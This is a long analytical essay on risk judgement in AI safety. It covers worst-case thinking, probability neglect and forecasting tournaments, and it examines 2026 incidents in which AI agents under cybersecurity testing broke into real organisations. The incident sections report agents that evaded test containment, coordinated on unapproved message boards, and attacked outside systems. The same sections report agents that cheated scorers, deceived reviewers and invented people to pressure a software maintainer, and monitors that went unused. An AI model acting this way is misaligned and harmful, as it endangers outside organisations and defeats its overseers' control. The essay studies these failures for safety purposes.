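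Unlike the students who sampled, practitioners can also read about dangers they have never met. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that parents who have read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a vaccination may give the risk more weight than doctors who know the same figure but have hardly ever seen it happen. They offer this as an illustration, not a result. An AI researcher who has read a great deal about catastrophe is partly in the parents' position.

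Even if practitioners acquire a habit from benchmarks, it may not carry over to other judgments. Kahneman and Klein give examples of skills that don't transfer between tasks within one profession, and careless habits may be just as specific. One interviewee, described earlier, worried about stolen server passwords but not about tampering with training data, which suggests that caution doesn't always transfer either.

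In their daily work, practitioners also see training runs crash and models make absurd mistakes. This could make them more cautious, or it could persuade them that such systems are too weak to be dangerous. The effect probably depends on the kind of catastrophe they have in mind. Seeing these failures could raise their estimate of the risk of accidents caused by incompetent systems while lowering their estimate of the risk from highly capable ones. For example, someone who sees an agent misread simple instructions has good reason to expect it to delete the wrong files one day, but may find it harder to believe that a later system could outwit its developers.

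Security and safety engineers rarely get feedback on catastrophe either. Smaller breaches and equipment faults may teach them how things go wrong, but an engineer can spend a career without learning whether a one-in-a-billion estimate was right. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, conclude that experts' estimates of safety risk are no more accurate than other people's, and that combining several experts' estimates doesn't make them more valid, though both practices make people more confident in the analysis. A habit of looking for failures may still help engineers notice hazards, but it doesn't qualify them to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

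Where intuition is unreliable, a statistical formula often does better. Lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgment with formulas, even though defaults are uncommon. But Kahneman and Klein note that a formula needs a body of similar cases and a measurable outcome, which an unprecedented catastrophe does not provide. They also recommend Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member spends two minutes writing down why. People can think of more criticisms when they assume the plan has failed. The exercise could help a team about to release an AI model identify hazards that no benchmark covers, though it would not show how likely they are.

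## Whether worst-case thinking distorts probability judgments

A premortem helps a team find causes of failure by having its members imagine that the plan has already failed. But critics of worst-case thinking argue that dwelling on a disaster can make it seem more likely or stop people from asking how likely it is. Whether they are right depends on whether people use the worst case as a research method, a decision rule or a prediction.

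### A method, a rule and a forecast

Suppose a company wants to try out an AI agent and puts the chance that it will leak customer data at 1 in 1,000. A leak would cost $5 million, and a containment system that would certainly prevent one costs $20,000. Three people could then use the worst case in different ways:

- An engineer designs the containment system as if the agent will try every possible way to get the data out.
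- A manager who wants to minimise the greatest possible loss buys the system, because $20,000 is less than $5 million.
- A forecaster says that the agent will leak the data.

Only the forecaster makes a claim about what will happen, and that claim conflicts with the company's own estimate. The engineer's assumption is compatible with any probability of a leak. The manager's rule can be expensive because it ignores probability. The expected loss without containment is only $5,000, and a company that compares expected costs would buy the system only if the chance of a leak were above 1 in 250.

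Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has listed several reasons for assuming the worst in AI safety research, and he thinks people often confuse them. One comes from cryptography, where the inventors of public-key encryption assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they knew this was seldom true. A method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions, but the reverse does not hold.

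Another reason concerns where effort does the most good. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as safety research advances. If the current chance is p, a little more progress reduces it by an amount proportional to

p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work is about 25 times as valuable at 50%. A researcher who considers catastrophe unlikely should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than expected, and one who considers it very likely should work on scenarios that are better than expected. In both cases, the researcher studies a different scenario from the one they predict. A commenter on Shlegeris's post added that the choice also depends on how tractable each scenario is and how many people already work on it.

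Some of Shlegeris's reasons do bear on likelihood. If a capable AI is searching for holes in its developers' safeguards, it will probably find even a rare one. A different argument is that most of the programs training could produce are misaligned, even though nothing is searching for the worst of them. Training would then probably produce a misaligned program, but if half the possible programs were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one. Shlegeris wrote that he had confused these two arguments until shortly before he published the list.

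The same confusion affects public arguments about AI. In one online exchange, someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 90% appealed to Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will. A critic replied that looking for failures helps prevent them but is a poor way to estimate how often they happen. The critic agreed that a very powerful misaligned system would exploit any weakness. But the 90% estimate also depended on developers ending up with such a system, and the critic saw no reason to assume that every training method that could produce one would.

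Worst-case assumptions can also make research harder than it needs to be. The commenter who raised the question of tractability wrote a doctoral thesis about such assumptions, and he expects most of them to make the AI safety problem unsolvable. He predicted that nobody could make a language model fully robust to attack with the techniques then available, though he thought Redwood's attempt at a highly reliable injury classifier would be instructive. The project fell well short of its goal.

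### Conservative predictions and conservative decisions

Rob Bensinger distinguishes conservative prediction from conservative decision-making, as in the toll bridge example described earlier. A forecaster who wants to sound cautious will tend to predict that a new technology will have modest effects, because large effects sound outlandish, whereas a cautious decision-maker prepares for large effects. Bensinger argues that people who see their role only as making cautious predictions push the discussion towards taking greater risks.

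A commenter gave the example of face masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many people, including epidemiologists, said there was little evidence that masks worked, and did not suggest wearing them anyway. That statement was a cautious prediction, but a cautious decision might have been to recommend masks, since wearing one was little trouble.

The distinction does not show how likely an AI disaster is, and Bensinger does not claim it does. He considers disaster very likely and says he would not make it a major priority if it were very unlikely. Someone can accept his advice about cautious decisions and still reject his prediction.

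### The charge against worst-case thinking

Bruce Schneier, who popularized the security mindset, is also one of the best-known critics of worst-case thinking. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, defines it as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He objects that people who think this way consider only the downsides of an action, demand proof that a disaster is impossible, and favor imagination over knowledge. He also objects that worst-case thinking can support either side of any argument. When volcanic ash from Iceland closed airports in 2010, people could imagine planes crashing if flights resumed or, if flights stayed grounded, patients dying because transplant organs did not arrive.

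Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, also discusses the "1% doctrine" attributed to Dick Cheney, the former US vice president. Under this doctrine, the government should respond to a 1% chance of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. A government that followed it would overstate the expected loss by a factor of 100, and could spend far more on prevention than the risk justified or start a war over a false alarm.

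These criticisms apply to the forecaster and partly to the manager, but not to the engineer, who only needs the containment system to work. In his essay, Schneier argues from examples such as nuclear power, air travel and terrorism, and does not measure how worst-case thinking affects anyone's estimates. As a remedy, he proposes that whoever wants a change should have to justify it. In AI, the two sides could disagree about which option is the change, since releasing a powerful new model alters the world and delaying it alters the developer's usual practice.

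### Electric shocks and small probabilities

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people feeling strong emotions focus on how bad an outcome is and give too little attention to how likely it is. His clearest evidence is an experiment in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Participants imagined taking part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome and said how much they would pay to avoid that outcome. This was a $20 penalty for some and a short, painful but harmless electric shock for others.

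| Outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Raising the chance from 1% to 99% multiplied the amount people would pay to avoid the $20 penalty by 18, but multiplied the amount they would pay to avoid the shock by only 1.4. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, so people offered about 70 times too much. They also overpaid to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty, which has an expected cost of 20 cents, but by a much smaller factor.

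Nobody in this experiment faced a real shock, and another experiment from the same paper has since failed to replicate. In the original, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Of those with only a 1% chance of getting what they chose, 70% chose the kiss, compared with 35% of those who were certain to get it. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found 47% and 51% respectively, a small difference in the opposite direction. It did not repeat the shock experiment.

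*Money does not stink* offers better support for Sunstein because its participants faced real outcomes. They gambled with either money or unpleasant smells, and the researchers matched each monetary loss to what the participant would pay to avoid the smell. The participants were less sensitive to probability when they gambled with smells. This suggests that the effect does not depend on imaginary stakes, although an unpleasant smell is much milder than a catastrophe.

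Sunstein's own experiment gave a weaker result. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk rose from one in a million to one in 100,000, the average payment rose by 173% among students who read a plain description, and by 81% among those who read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The difference between the two increases was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant. Neither group's average payment came close to rising tenfold, as the risk did.

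People often ignore differences between small probabilities even when they feel no strong emotion. Sunstein cites a study in which people offered the same average insurance premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these risks and so had nothing to compare it with. But in another study, people were willing to pay only 20% more to reduce a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

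This insensitivity can also make people too relaxed, because they tend to treat a risk as zero once it falls below some threshold. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, that risk adds up to about 1 in 80. A developer who dismisses a one-in-a-million failure in a service that answers a million queries a day makes the same mistake. Sunstein also makes this point, and in *Worst-Case Scenarios* he recommends reminding people of real disasters when they are neglecting a danger.

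Fear does not always change what people do. In one study that Sunstein describes, the probability of a loss affected how much people would pay for a risky investment but hardly affected how worried they felt. An AI researcher can therefore be anxious about a catastrophe and still make decisions that take its probability into account. None of these experiments involved machine learning practitioners or people whose job is to assess risk.

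The charge that worst-case thinking distorts probability judgments is also weaker when nobody knows the probability. Sunstein accepts that people who can't assign probabilities "might do well to focus on the worst case". He adds that experts and governments can do much better when they have information about likelihood. Many AI risks fall between these two cases, because experts can estimate a probability but have little evidence for it.

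### How a longer description raises an estimate

Probability neglect means giving an estimate too little weight. Worst-case thinking could also change the estimate itself. Schneier's *The Psychology of Security (Part 2)* (2008) describes an experiment before the 1976 US presidential election. People asked to imagine Jimmy Carter winning were more likely to predict that he would, and the same was true for Gerald Ford. Other researchers have replicated this kind of result several times.

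Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain a related effect. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description. A description that lists several ways in which an event could happen usually gets more support than a general one. For example, "death due to an accident" and "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" mean the same thing, but people tend to give the longer version a higher probability.

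Suppose a manager assigns a support of 1 to "the agent damages customer data" and 9 to "it does not". The judged chance of damage is 1/10, or 10%. A colleague then describes the damage as deleting records, overwriting them, copying them to the wrong account or harming them in some other way, which raises its total support to 1.5. The judged chance is now 1.5/10.5, or about 14%. If the colleague had instead listed ways the trial could go well, raising the support for "it does not" to 12, the judged chance would have fallen to 1/13, or about 8%. The agent and the evidence about it are the same in all three cases.

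A detailed account of how AI could cause a catastrophe may therefore raise readers' estimates of its probability without giving them new evidence. But the theory does not determine which estimate is most accurate. A reader who had never considered overwritten records may have started with too low an estimate, in which case the longer description corrected an error.

Contradictory answers show an error in judgment. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes of loss, which includes terrorism. Support theory may also explain why the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a higher median probability of extinction when the question specified that people would lose control of AI. But different people answered the two versions, so chance differences between the groups could also have contributed.

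Tversky and Koehler found that these inconsistencies were smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. A company could try to reduce them by asking how many of 1,000 similar trials would end in a leak.

### What people miss when a list is incomplete

Estimates can also be too low because a list leaves things out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of why a car might fail to start, and varied how the diagrams divided the causes. People were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Adding detail to the whole diagram or to some of its branches had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made that kind of problem seem more important.

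Suppose a complete diagram attributes 20% of failures to fuel, 15% to ignition and 10% to "all other problems". If someone removes the fuel and ignition branches, "all other problems" should rise to 45%. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) confirmed that people do not move the full probability of the missing branches to this category, and tested three explanations:

- People can't easily think of causes that the diagram doesn't mention.
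- They are unsure which category some causes belong to.
- They trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important.

People had trouble thinking of missing causes, which could broadly make their probability estimates less accurate. Uncertainty about categories could make the problem worse.

A safety benchmark resembles these diagrams because it usually tests only the harms its designers thought to list. If engineers respond to it as people responded to the diagrams, they will underestimate the harms it omits. This error comes from reading an incomplete list and doesn't require long experience with average scores, so newcomers could make it as easily as veterans.

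Listing more failures corrects this error but can introduce the opposite one. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and tampers with it. He considers this unlikely, but suspects that about 100 other scenarios are equally plausible. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one will happen is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

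Someone who dismissed each scenario separately would miss a substantial combined risk. But people are bad at distinguishing small probabilities, and an assessor who gave each scenario 1% because it felt "unlikely" would put the combined risk at 63%. Small errors in the individual estimates would then add up to a large error in the total.

A team can reduce both errors by separating the search for possible failures from the estimate of their probability. It could use a premortem to list as many failures as possible, then estimate the total probability of failure from the record of similar projects and divide that total among the causes. It should also describe how the project could succeed in as much detail as how it could fail. An unprecedented catastrophe has no such record, so the team would still have to rely on judgment for the total.

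### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

Forecasting tournaments test judgment by asking for numerical probabilities and comparing them with what happens. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war and for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants discussed their reasons for months and had incentives to persuade each other, but the gap hardly narrowed.

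Either group could be wrong for reasons familiar to psychologists. The experts had spent more time imagining how AI might cause a disaster, which could have inflated their estimates, and people who already feared AI may have been more likely to choose the subject. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year or two, so they may have learned to expect little change.

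The institute then organised a more intensive debate among 22 people who disagreed strongly. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point, and neither side moved much towards the other.

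The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics could evidently imagine AI going very badly but mainly doubted that it would cause a catastrophe this century, which is hard to explain as a simple failure to notice the danger.

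In 2025 the institute checked the original tournament's short-term forecasts. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so that July. This counts against the idea that thinking about AI disasters had made the experts overestimate the speed of AI progress. It does not show that their estimates of extinction risk were right, since a system can be very good at mathematics without being dangerous. The institute found no clear link between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

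Nobody can yet score the extinction forecasts, and nobody would be left to score them after an extinction. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which forecasts were better. Extinction forecasts of 3% and 0.38% imply survival chances of 97% and 99.62%, so if humanity survives, an observer who initially trusted both forecasters equally should put only 50.7% on the more optimistic one having been right.

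Repeated events would distinguish the two forecasters much more clearly. If each forecaster applied their original estimate to every one of 200 independent disasters, the chance that none would happen would be about 0.2% on the higher estimate and 47% on the lower one. Smaller AI accidents, such as deleted databases, could be numerous enough for this kind of test, and scoring forecasts of them would show who predicts them well. But a forecaster could predict these accidents well and still be wrong about extinction, because the two depend on different facts about AI.

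## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about testing

In 2026, AI models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The published reports contain no probability estimates from before the incidents that could be scored for accuracy, but they show what the testers had prepared for.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

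OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach of Hugging Face to tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately, but they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and took limited private data from Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on an unapproved message board and about 700 in the attack.

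Impossible tasks were part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. On an ordinary benchmark, an impossible question does little harm, because every competitor gets it wrong and the ranking stays the same. But these agents rarely gave up, and some took increasing risks. Most already had the string they needed, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but the attack did not improve their scores.

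OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also left out the safeguards it uses in public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, a team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who responded did not know about the board. Staff repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

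### Four companies and one contractor

The announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

All six incidents took place in tests run with Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

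Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, someone who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had a 96% chance of finding none of the six. But Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its review, so finding them was evidently not very difficult once someone looked. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

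The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists similar cases at Meta and Google. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during an Irregular test. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. OpenAI also had a separate case with Irregular. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI says the model mistakenly attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. One of Anthropic's three incidents began the same way.

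*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has confirmed that the breaches at the four companies were part of the same issue. Because they had a common cause, they should not count as four independent failures. Constantin argues that four laboratories separately losing control of their models would have raised concerns about capability, whereas one misconfigured test environment raises concerns about managing suppliers. The shared fault explains why the models were online but not why some kept attacking. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer Anthropic model stopped.

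### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives this breakdown:

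| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic later reviewed the case and found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people. The company said its newer models were less likely to behave this way.

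The overall figure of 8.2% has a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. Neither estimates how often these models misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and set every agent a hacking challenge, which few users do. In some runs, mistaken instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. The overall figure also depends on which models AISI tested. If it had tested only Mythos 5, it would have reported 20.9%.

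The interval is probably too narrow even as a rate for this test. It assumes independent runs, but one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single agent's sustained effort.

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's one in 23,500. Much of that gap may come from differences in test conditions and counting, since Anthropic counted only successful intrusions and most of its tests were not AISI's challenge. OpenAI found that changing the conditions by giving a model ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by as much as a factor of 100 or more. Nobody knows whether the same reduction would apply to AISI's challenge.

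### What earlier tests had predicted

Testers already knew that agents cheat on hard tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-made summary of a METR report from May, says agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. About 25 of the 44 incidents METR analysed involved deception. The summary also mentions an Anthropic system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The card described an agent that widened a margin of error to make a cheated result "look plausible" to a human reviewer.

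These findings were a good guide to the kind of behaviour that followed, but they measured cheating within a task. To predict the breaches, testers would also have had to estimate how often an agent would leave the task and attack someone outside it, and whether the barriers around the test would contain it. Higher scores on hacking benchmarks would not have helped them estimate either. Claude broke into the three organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, that were well within its known abilities.

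AISI acknowledges that the behaviour in its test occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well.

The Hugging Face attack also surprised people who study dangerous AI for a living, including Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, who wrote about her surprise on the blog Planned Obsolescence. An excessive focus on average scores is unlikely to explain her surprise.

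OpenAI may have had better evidence than it used. When it later searched the training records of the model mainly responsible, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run. But by then it had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so an earlier search might have found less.

The organisations therefore made different mistakes. Anthropic did not notice the hazard because nobody there knew that the machines were online. AISI knew that its agents had internet access but relied on an outdated estimate of the risk. At OpenAI, some staff had seen the warning signs, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests had incomplete information. A better estimate of rare failure rates might have helped AISI, but Anthropic would still not have known about the open connection, and the warning at OpenAI would still not have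 reached the right people.

### Tests as measurements and tests as hazards

One reading of these incidents is that machine learning teams treated tests as measurements, while security engineers would have treated them as hazards. Older benchmarks could hardly hurt anyone, since a program that misread a handwritten digit only lost a point. But an agent with internet access can do damage during a test, and testers who want to measure its full ability remove the safeguards that would have limited the damage.

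The organisations' own reports give this reading considerable support. Anthropic writes that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and now wants test environments to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in. It lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests as they ran. AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice to rest safety on as few assumptions as possible.

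Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already", so a check just before public release comes too late. Axios quotes his post in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

The other reading is that the faults were ordinary misconfigurations, which people found and contained before anything terrible happened. O'Brien (2026) argues in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that the breakouts reveal flaws in evaluation, not rogue models. Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure; the harness is the software around the model. Irregular also denied that there had been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

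This second reading fits the Irregular cases well but the Hugging Face breach poorly. OpenAI had tested the barrier around its agents, and the agents got past it using previously unknown flaws. The reading also only partly explains the AISI cases, where agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions for solving the task.

People also contained some incidents better than others. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alert, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Anthropic's first incident went unnoticed for about three months. The known losses were small, but AISI warns that in several cases worse outcomes were narrowly avoided because someone was paying attention.

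Both readings can be true, since a misconfiguration put a machine online and nobody noticed for lack of checks. Security engineers expect some misconfigurations, so they add a second barrier. But security specialists were involved in these failures too. Irregular describes itself as the "first frontier security lab", and OpenAI's security team handled the July outage. Everyone running these tests was also studying attacks, which is worst-case work. The incidents are good evidence that testers treated dangerous tests too much like measurements, but much weaker evidence that a background in machine learning benchmarks was the cause.

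### Why the cases cannot identify a cultural cause

To show that machine learning culture was to blame, researchers would need to know how often tests run by different kinds of team go wrong. If machine learning teams were responsible for eight of ten incidents and ran 80% of the tests, their incident rate would be the same as everyone else's. If they ran only 40% of the tests, their rate would be six times everyone else's. The reports don't give these shares, and a fair comparison would also have to cover tests of the same models with similar access to the internet.

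The known cases are also a selected group, since a laboratory that never checks its records would appear safer than one that does. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and Google confirmed its case after a newspaper asked. More cases emerged as companies and outside researchers kept looking. On 24 September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics site in June. In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that models under test had read confidential records at Indian organisations. None of those organisations had detected the intrusions themselves, according to Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026).

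After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", though they did show that the risk was real. Later disclosures make a pattern of incidents much more plausible, but they don't explain it.

Several other causes could produce the same mistakes. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Responsibility for internet access was divided between the laboratories and a contractor, and each could assume that the other had checked. There were also few agreed practices to follow. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during tests. A team of security engineers with the same deadlines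 and the same contractor might have made the same mistakes.

The investigations were not designed to settle this question. METR studied what the agents did and why, but did not examine OpenAI's investigation or planned remedies. Its staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse more than 1,000 long transcripts. They also let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One commenter on a repost of the report still wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

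Irregular's account is harder to check. A critic quoted by The Record complained that it gave no dates and no criteria for verifying the promised improvements, and that nothing in it "is falsifiable by an outside reader".

METR has since called for deeper investigations, which could take weeks or months according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The findings could explain why the agents acted as they did. To find out why the staff had not expected this behaviour, investigators would also have to interview them and read what they wrote before the tests, including any estimates of what might go wrong.

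## Waiting for demonstrated failures before acting on a risk

In late May 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet. The company announced a pause in some of its training in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The delay was partly an oversight, but many people defend waiting as a policy. The demonstrated-failure norm is the expectation that someone should show a risk in a real system before anyone acts on it.

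People can imagine far more failures than they can prevent, and asking for a demonstration removes most of the speculation. A demonstration also shows engineers where the fault is, so they don't spend months repairing something that was never going to break. Once they can reproduce a failure, they can test a repair by trying to make the failure happen again, which they can't do if the failure is only hypothetical. Carlini, for example, ran a real attack against each successive repair to the image defence SABRE and showed that the repairs had not worked.

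The norm of waiting for demonstrated failures suits machine learning, where researchers usually give a new method little weight until it beats an existing score. But computer security, which supporters of the habituation claim often cite as a model, has a stricter version of this norm.

### Proof of concept in computer security

Security researchers say "POC or GTFO", where POC stands for proof of concept and GTFO is a vulgar way of telling someone to leave. Someone who claims to have found a flaw gets credit only after demonstrating a working attack, ideally against a product in use, but at least against a toy program. The writer lc recommended this custom to alignment researchers in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023). "Wordcelism" is slang for relying too much on verbal argument.

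According to lc, attacks that sound convincing often fail in practice because of small technical details, many of which competent defenders put there on purpose. People who don't know these details start "seeing ghosts", a chess term for fearing attacks the opponent doesn't have.

The post illustrates this with an invented conversation from the 1980s. Someone warns the developer of fingerd, a program that answers queries over a network, that an attacker could exploit the way it handles memory. In the first version, they guess how the attack would work and agree on a defence, but the real attack works differently and most of the internet goes down.

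In the second version, the developer asks for a proof of concept. The critic spends eight weeks on it, finds that the original guess was wrong, and returns with an 868-byte password for a field that holds 64 bytes. The excess overwrites the address that the program jumps to next, so the program runs the attacker's code. The developer responds by preventing the program from running anything stored in the part of memory that holds the password.

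The internet still goes down in the second version, because a cleverer attacker finds a way round the new defence. lc presents this version as an improvement, since the discussion at least started from a correct understanding of the problem. But the demonstration led to a narrow repair. As lc acknowledges, someone with a security mindset would have changed the programming language or its compiler to make this kind of error impossible.

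A bug in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, shows another drawback of the norm. Its developers fixed the bug in their source code in February 2026 but did not release a new version, because nobody yet knew that it created a security hole. They released one after OpenAI found that attackers could use the bug to run their own code on affected systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The delay left users exposed for months after the fix was written.

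In later discussions of lc's post, one reader argued that when a critic claims a program has a particular flaw, the developer can reasonably ask to see it. But the critic doesn't need an example to doubt a developer who claims to be almost certain that the program has no serious flaws, because so many similar claims have turned out to be false.

Other readers gave cases in which security experts had acted without a demonstration. Firefox's developers treated certain browser crashes as security holes, presuming that attackers could exploit some of them. Cryptographers held a conference in 2006 on protecting codes against quantum computers, when the best demonstration of the threat was factoring 15 into 3 and 5. But both groups had other strong evidence. Firefox's developers knew of thousands of similar bugs that attackers could exploit, and the cryptographers had an algorithm that would break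 existing codes on a large enough quantum computer. Alignment researchers have no comparable record of past failures, and they disagree about the theory. One reviewer of the post proposed a milder rule, that they should either produce a proof of concept or admit to being unsure.

### Warnings that leave room for argument

Yudkowsky criticized the norm in a 2017 essay, *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The essay draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with about 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

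Yudkowsky argues that people who suspect a fire hesitate to leave because they are afraid of looking foolish. They readily respond to a fire alarm, which is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, because everyone knows that an alarm makes it acceptable to leave. He expects no such signal for AGI. Every sign of danger will be open to argument, so people who wait for one that everybody accepts will wait too long.

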